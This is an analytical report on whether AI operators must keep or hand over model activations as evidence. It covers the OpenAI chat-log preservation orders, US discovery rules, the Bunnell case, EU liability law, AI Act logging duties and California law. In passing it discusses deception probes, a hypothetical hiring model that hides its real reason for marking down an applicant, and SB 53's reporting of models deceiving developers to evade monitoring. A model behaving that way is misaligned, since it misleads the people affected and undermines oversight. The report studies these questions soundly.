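A court can order an operator to keep records it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users have asked it to erase. A federal court in New York did this to OpenAI in 2025 and later made the company give 20 million chats to the plaintiffs. The case is about copyright and the records are text, but it is the closest guide to how an American court might treat a log of activations.

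### The order to stop deleting chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers later joined the litigation (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers say that ChatGPT also reproduces their articles for users, and its conversation logs could show how often this happens.

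In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of these logs. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because of privacy law.

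OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of chats and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang refused to reconsider and described a user who reads Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If many users do this, the remaining chats will understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

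An operator that kept activations selectively would face the same argument. For example, if it saved them only for conversations that its own deception probe had cleared, a court would have good reason to distrust the sample.

OpenAI's main objection was privacy. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that the demand conflicted with the company's commitments to its users. Wang told a hearing that the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

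The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI explained that it never stored the zero-retention customers' prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve. Much the same was true of activations, because the order covered records that OpenAI was already writing and then deleting, and did not require it to record anything new.

In October, the two sides agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

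### From keeping logs to handing them over

The publishers first asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for conversations involving the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. In Wang's view, the smaller volume of chats, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties could use the chats adequately protected users' privacy. Stein affirmed the decision in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered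 OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) makes these allegations, among others:

- OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them.
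- It replaced more than a million chats in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, some of them after the May 2025 order.
- It first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer.
- It told the court that it had no way to search large numbers of chats, although it held 78 million that it had already de-identified and could search.

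OpenAI responded in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide claims without a trial.

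### What a similar order would mean for stored activations

If an operator had kept activations for those 20 million chats, the publishers could have asked for them too. At 2,000 tokens per chat and Kimi K2's dimensions, a single-layer log would be 573 TB, which fits on about twenty large disks, and a full log would be 35 PB. An operator that had kept only text could recompute the activations for about $80,000, at the $2 per million tokens used earlier, and a court might not find that excessive in a case of this size.

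Removing names from activations would be harder than removing them from chats, because redacting a chat does not change the activations already computed from it. The operator would have to recompute the activations from the redacted text and hand those over instead.

A court could instead let experts examine the activations on the operator's premises. The publishers inspected OpenAI's training data this way, on laptops that OpenAI provided in a room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. An expert testing a new probe would need much more computing power than someone searching text, and would depend even more on the operator.

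The dispute over searching also shows why an operator should check what its own researchers can do before it tells a court that it can't recover or analyse activations.

### When an American operator must keep evidence

In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence comes from court decisions. It begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the party must then suspend routine deletion of relevant records.

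In the running example, the user complains on day 60. Unless the operator had earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, its duty to keep any surviving relevant records would begin at about that time. It would have done nothing wrong by discarding the activations within moments of the answer, or by deleting the text on day 30 under an ordinary policy. If it still had the text but no activations, it should also keep everything needed for a replay.

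Federal Rule 26(b)(1) limits the duty by requiring evidence requests to be proportional to the needs of the case. A court weighs, among other things, the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. *The 2015 Civil Rules Package As Transmitted to Congress* (Allman, 2015) covers the amendments that made proportionality part of the definition of what a party can request.

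OpenAI's duty to save new data lasted 136 days. The table shows how much data an operator handling a trillion tokens a day would accumulate in that time if a court ordered it to save everything.

| Record | Size after 136 days | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 544 TB | $7,600 |
| One layer | 1.95 EB | $27 million |
| All 61 layers | 119 EB | $1.7 billion |

A full log would be out of proportion to almost any dispute. An order covering one layer for one customer's account might not be.

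### What happens when evidence is lost

Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence. Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three findings that a court must make before it can act:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit.
2. It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
3. Nobody can restore or replace the information through other evidence.

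If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order only the measures needed to repair the harm. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury to do the same, or decide the case against that party.

Carelessness alone is not enough for these harsher penalties. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this before the rule changed in 2015. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, counts five that had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances. JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* says the drafters did not take "reasonable steps" to mean perfection.

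The third finding matters most for activations. Suppose the operator deleted its single-layer log of the disputed conversation on day 70, after the complaint. If it still had the text and the weights, it could argue that a replay replaced the lost log, and a matching fingerprint would strengthen this argument. But if the user claimed that a hardware fault had affected the original answer, a replay would not replace the lost evidence, and the operator could face penalties. Losing the text would be worse, since the operator might have no other way to recover the conversation.

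### Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell

Rule 37(e) deals with information that a party has lost, but in a 2007 case a court required a website to start saving information it had never kept. Film studios were suing the operators of TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find files to download. The studios wanted to know which files users had requested and from which IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. TorrentSpy's servers held this information in random-access memory (RAM), a computer's working memory, for less than six hours and never wrote it to disk.

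In May 2007, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian ordered the operators to start saving the data (LLRX, *E-Discovery Update*, 2007). The operators objected in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion for Review* that the court was forcing them to create records that would not otherwise exist. The digital rights group EFF (2009) pointed out that the ruling could apply very widely, because nearly every digital device depends on data in RAM.

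District Judge Cooper upheld the order in August 2007 (*Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*). According to Slaw's *Ephemeral Data*, the operators had argued that six hours was too short for the data to count as "stored", but the court found no support for that in the text of the rule.

Several facts limit the decision's reach. Proskauer's *Discovery Ruling Raises Significant Privacy and eDiscovery Concerns* (2007) notes that the data might have decided the case, that the studios could not get it elsewhere, and that the operators had not credibly shown an undue burden. Rogers (2007), in *The Sky Is Not Falling!*, points out that the operators could have recorded the data by switching on their server's logging function. Chooljian did not make the operators pay the studios' legal fees for data already lost. Security Kernels' *Battering Ram* (2007) quotes her finding that this loss had not violated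 any preservation order.

### Whether the same reasoning reaches activations

The table compares the TorrentSpy data with activations.

| | TorrentSpy's data | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Time in memory | Less than six hours | Often milliseconds for the residual stream, up to a day for some KV caches |
| Way to save it | Existing logging function | Capture software that the operator may have to build |
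| Size | Perhaps a few hundred bytes per request | 29 MB per conversation for one layer, 1.75 GB for all |
| Other sources | None | Replay, if the text and weights survive |
| What it shows | Which files users requested | A pattern that an expert must interpret |

The short lifetime of activations is probably the weakest reason to treat them differently. If data held for six hours counts as stored, it is hard to say why data held for one second would not, and a cache entry that lasts a day is easily covered by the ruling. Volume and cost are better reasons, but both depend on how much data a court asks for. Saving one layer's activations for a user who has a hundred 2,000-token conversations a day would take about 3 GB a day.

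The strongest reason for a judge not to make the operator build a system for capturing activations is that the operator can recompute them by replay for less than a cent. That reason no longer applies if the model is about to become unavailable or the two sides disagree about whether a replay is accurate.

An order like the one in *Bunnell* can also capture only future activations. It could help in a case about a model that keeps giving the same kind of false answer, but not in a case about a single answer from sixty days ago. A trial court decided *Bunnell*, so other courts do not have to follow it.

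No court appears to have ordered an operator to preserve or produce activations. The orders in the OpenAI case refer to output logs and conversations.

### The EU's new liability rules

European law approaches missing evidence differently. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

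The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A user injured by a false answer about a medicine might have a claim, but one who lost money on a bad investment would not. The operator could also object that the directive does not treat information as a product, so the user would have to argue that the defect was in the software that produced the answer.

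Under Article 9, once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes, but the claimant no longer has to prove the defect.

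These articles give an operator a strong reason to disclose what it holds. They do not require it to keep activations, because evidence that it never stored is not at its disposal. It is less clear whether they could require it to recreate activations by running saved text through a saved model. According to the directive's preamble, evidence can include new documents that a defendant creates by compiling or classifying what it has. The law firm CMS expects that defendants will have to prepare understandable summaries for claimants. A claimant might argue that replay is a similar task, but the operator could reply that it creates new evidence instead of organising what exists.

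Article 10 also gives operators some reason to keep records. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it. A verifiable record would help an operator rebut that presumption. Claims can arise up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries, so an operator would do better to keep text and weights for that long than to store activations. A product can also be presumed defective if it lacks logging equipment that other laws require, which makes the AI Act's record-keeping duties relevant.

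### Whether an operator benefits from keeping records

Activations might help to clear the operator of a claim that it had deceived the user if the model made an honest mistake, but they could become the user's best evidence if the model represented its answer as false. The operator must decide what to keep before it knows which case it will face, and a deception probe's errors could mislead a court in either one.

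Keeping no logs looks safer for an operator that mainly fears lawsuits. American law does not generally penalise an operator for never recording activations before it has reason to expect a dispute, and under the EU directive it has to disclose only what it already has. The order against OpenAI also gave business customers a reason to want zero data retention, because it did not cover the conversations of customers who had that arrangement.

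That protection also leaves an operator without the records it would need to show that a complaint is unfounded or to investigate its own model. Keeping the text and weights is a reasonable compromise. The operator should set the retention period in advance and apply it consistently, because deleting records only when they look damaging could lead a court to find intent under Rule 37(e).

Competition may still push operators towards keeping less data. When Anthropic decided to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, it said the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, Axios reports. Anthropic accepted that risk to detect attacks spread over several requests. A legal duty on every operator to retain data would remove much of the commercial disadvantage.

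## The EU AI Act: whether its record-keeping duties reach activations

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies behind them must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act's logging rules do not mention activations, so whether an operator would have to save them depends largely on what counts as an event. No court has had reason to decide that yet, because the logging duty does not begin until December 2027.

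### The duties to record, keep and hand over

The Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops it and offers it under its own name, and its deployers, the organisations that use it. If an employer buys software to sort job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Article 12 governs what the system must be able to record. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

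- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping deployers monitor it in use

The Act specifies minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

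Article 12 requires the recording function to work "over the lifetime of the system", which Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, takes to mean until the system is decommissioned. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, separately sets how long providers must store the logs. They must keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers.

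Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs on a reasoned request, to the extent that the provider controls them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*).

If the disputed conversation had taken place on a high-risk system, its logs should therefore still exist when the user complained on day 60.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

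These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason.

According to the law firm Cooley, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. It is 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

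Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system released before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool released in 2026 and then left unchanged could run for years without Article 12 logs, although software built on language models rarely stays the same for that long. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't been modified.

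### Whether an event can be an internal state

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and for some purposes a record of inputs and outputs may not be enough. Suppose a hiring model infers from a CV that the applicant is pregnant and marks her down, but gives a gap in her employment as the reason. The text would look ordinary, but a probe of the model's activations might show that it had represented the pregnancy. This alone would not prove that the pregnancy affected the score. Still, the logs are meant partly to help identify risks, and discrimination is one of the main risks of hiring tools.

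Other parts of the Act give this broad reading some support. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 8 still requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. If reading activations became routine, logs that are adequate today might be inadequate in a few years.

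That point has not arrived. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged their deception probe insufficient as a robust defence, and it is hard to call a method generally acknowledged while its own developers doubt it in this way. Article 14 also concerns the tools that overseers have while a system is in use, and does not require anyone to store what those tools read.

The wording of Article 12 mostly favours a narrower reading, in which events are things like requests, results, errors and alarms. In ordinary software, a log is a list of separate, timestamped occurrences. A language model changes millions of numbers for every token it processes, and if each change counted as an event, everything would. The minimum list of what remote biometric identification systems must log also supports the narrower reading. Face-recognition systems compute internal vectors too, but the list omits them, even though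 lawmakers singled out this use for extra detail. Because the list is only a minimum, the omission suggests what lawmakers had in mind but does not prove that internal states are excluded.

The recitals, which explain the law's aims, add little. Recital 71 repeats that high-risk systems should allow the automatic recording of events. *AI logging under the EU AI Act* (datenschutz notizen), which cites the recital, describes logs as chronological records of events, actions and relevant inputs.

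The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk, so they also leave open whether the record-keeping duties reach activations. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for those systems. Neither set will bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

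### The draft standards

Two technical standards will make Article 12's requirements more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that both were unfinished in June 2026, with the international one at the final draft stage. The European draft was open for comment from 28 May to 27 July, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European standard's catalogue entry lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, only six months before the Annex III duties begin.

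The European standard could make it easier for providers to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers that follow a standard are presumed to comply once the Commission has checked it and listed it in the Official Journal. A related European standard, on quality management, has been in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

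Both drafts contain phrases that could cover activations. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or a change in circumstances. Read literally, this definition includes every activation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, allows logs to include snapshots of a system's condition and gives "model state" as an example.

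The surrounding text is much narrower. Under the European draft, a system logs events according to criteria the provider has chosen beforehand. The examples are changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing resources, security and data quality, none of which concerns what a model represents internally. Under the international draft, logs *can* include model state, which might mean only which version was running. The draft requires logging events in relation to inputs and outputs, and selecting them according to risk and the most efficient way of managing it. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, entries under the same draft must mainly record details of errors and how the system handled them, with times, components and users.

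According to the European draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or provider must be able to use the logs to reconstruct enough of the system's behaviour to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The saved text, a hash of the weights and a TOPLOC fingerprint would serve this aim better than raw activations and take up far less space.

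Under the international draft, a provider that logged activations would have to justify any constraints on the log due to storage or privacy, and specify what happens when the log's memory is overloaded. An operator using DMI-Lib's best-effort policy, which stops recording some requests when buffer space runs low, would have to describe that policy in its technical documentation.

The European draft could also lengthen storage periods. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This may take much longer than six months, which is a reason to keep the records small.

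On the present texts, Article 12 probably does not require a provider to record activations, but it probably does cover alarms from a probe that the provider already runs. The international draft lists attacks, unwanted bias and unfamiliar inputs among the things that should trigger a log entry when automated monitoring detects them. A probe is one way to detect them, and its alarm is an event even on the narrow reading.

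### What researchers find missing from Article 12 logs

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also argues that ordinary logs fall short of Article 12, but for a different reason. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems make decisions together, because many serious failures come from unclear authority or from human reviewers who do not really review anything.

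The paper proposes recording when authority passes between person and system, what role the system was meant to play and what role it actually played, when a person checked its work, how the two corrected misunderstandings, and who made the final decision. It illustrates the idea with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case.

In that case, which closely resembles the running example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The passenger had a screenshot of the answer, and the tribunal did not need to know whether the chatbot had internally represented the answer as false, so activations would have added nothing to his claim. They would matter more to an authority that wanted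 to know why the system gave the answer and whether it would do so again.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about a fictional bank. A customer follows the advice of the bank's mortgage assistant, learns later that the product was unsuitable, and complains months after the assistant's launch. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template and settings were active, and who approved them. The paper notes that these details are often scattered across different tools and emails. An investigator would also need most of them for a replay.

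### What happens to activations that an operator chooses to keep

A provider may choose to record activations even if it doesn't have to. Article 19 would then apply if the recordings count as logs "automatically generated" by a high-risk system. The table gives the most likely answers for such a system, but none is certain.

| Record | Must the system be able to record it? | Does the six-month minimum apply if it does? |
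|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, errors, relevant inputs and outputs | Probably | Yes |
| Alarm from a probe | Probably, if the provider runs one | Yes |
| Routine probe scores that raised no alarm | Probably not | Probably |
| Activations saved to explain decisions | Probably not | Probably |
| Activations sampled to train new probes | No | Unclear |
| KV cache | No | Probably not |

For the last two rows, the answer depends on why the operator keeps the data. A KV cache exists to save computation, and a rule requiring operators to keep every cache for six months would make little sense. Activations saved so that someone can later check how the system worked have the same purpose as any other log. A provider that built a system to record them would struggle to argue that they are too detailed to count as logs.

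If the record-keeping duties cover activations, they may discourage providers from logging them. A provider that planned to keep activations for sixty days would have to keep them for six months, which about triples the storage. Authorities could also request the activations. A provider can avoid both by recording only the basic events, or by computing a probe score, acting on it and storing only the alarms.

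The six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law requires earlier deletion. If a user asks for the erasure of logs that Article 12 clearly requires, the provider can cite its legal duty to keep them. That argument is close to circular for activations, because the duty would exist only if the provider had chosen to record them. The provider would still have to justify the log under the GDPR's data minimisation principle.

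### General-purpose models

Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply to AI systems, which are complete products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Kimi K2, which are components that companies can build into many products. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 53 requires a model's provider to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and to give useful information to companies that build on the model. Both describe the model as a whole, so neither includes records of individual conversations.

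Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and document and report serious incidents, such as those that lead to a death or serious damage to someone's health. The "relevant information" they must report about an incident could include activations they already have, but the article does not require them to collect any.

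The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, goes into more detail. Companies that sign it agree to submit a first incident report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and to keep incident records for at least five years. Their analysis of the cause should cover the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. The code comes closest to activations in its appendix on evaluations, under which companies should give evaluators adequate access to the model, which can include access to its activations. But evaluators can produce new activations whenever they run a test, so this access does not create a record of the model's interactions with users.

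Article 91 also lets the Commission, through the AI Office, request documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include stored activations. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means". With deep enough access, its experts could run a saved conversation through the model and read the activations. The Act's strongest power over internal states therefore depends on replay, which works only if someone has kept the text and the exact model.

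### A tool that screens CVs

Suppose a software company builds a tool on Kimi K2, runs it on its own servers and sells it to employers across the EU. The tool ranks a million job applications a year, using 2,000 tokens for each. It is high-risk under Annex III, so if the company releases it after 2 December 2027, Article 12 applies from the start.

The company should at least log the time of each ranking, the application and job description, the result, the versions of the model and prompt, and any errors or alarms. If it follows the ICML paper's advice, it will also record whether a recruiter reviewed the ranking or accepted it without review. The company and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for six months.

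In six months the tool processes about a billion tokens. At the prices used earlier, the records would cost very little.

| Record for six months | Size | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 GB | Less than $1 |
| Token numbers and fingerprints | 12 GB | Less than $1 |
| One layer | 14.3 TB | $200 |
| All 61 layers | 874 TB | $12,200 |

A full log is implausible for a large chatbot, but a company of this kind could probably afford to store every layer, so it could not easily rely on cost if an authority read Article 12 broadly. It would do better to argue that replay provides the same information. Suppose a rejected applicant complains on day 60 that the tool marked her down for being pregnant. The company can recompute the activations for her application for less than a cent, then change the passage that suggests the pregnancy and see whether her score rises. That test gives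 stronger evidence of discrimination than a probe alone, and it cannot be run on stored activations.

The company must keep the model available for that to work. After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

A company that rents a closed model through an API is in a weaker position. It can log the text, but the activations exist only on the developer's servers and were never under the company's control. If the developer retires the model after three months, nobody outside the developer can replay the application. The company should therefore try to negotiate access to the old version for at least as long as it keeps its logs. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, as adopted in 2024, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the underlying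 model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

### A general chatbot

The running example would probably fall outside these logging rules. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A user's question about a medicine does not turn a general chatbot into a medical device. Its operator has no duty to record the conversation under Article 12 or to keep it for six months under Article 19. On day 60, the user would depend on the operator's own retention policy.

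The way people use a chatbot can change whether it counts as high-risk. If an employer sets it up to rank applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the logging duties that follow, which few employers who paste CVs into a chatbot are likely to expect.

If the false answer put the user in hospital, the rules on general-purpose models might require a developer whose model poses systemic risk to report the incident and explain the model's part in it. The developer would need the conversation to do that properly, even though no rule had required it to save the conversation.

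The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising most systems in which the same company or group developed both the chatbot and the model. Orrick notes that the changes also clarify the Office's powers to request information and to carry out remote and on-site inspections. An inspector could look at any activations the company had stored, but storing none would not break the logging rules.

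### Other record-keeping laws

California has a longer retention period for hiring. Since October 2025, its civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. This covers data that employers use in such a system and data that results from its use, whether or not it counts as an event. If a vendor sent an employer a probe score for bias with every ranking, the employer would probably have to keep those scores.

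The rules apply to records that the employer creates or receives, so they usually wouldn't cover activations that never leave the vendor's servers. If the CV company did have to store them for four years, a single-layer log would take up 115 TB, with disks costing about $1,600, and a full log would take up 7 PB, with disks costing about $98,000.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bears more directly on a model's internal state. It requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Activations could be important evidence of such deception, but the law does not require developers to record them.
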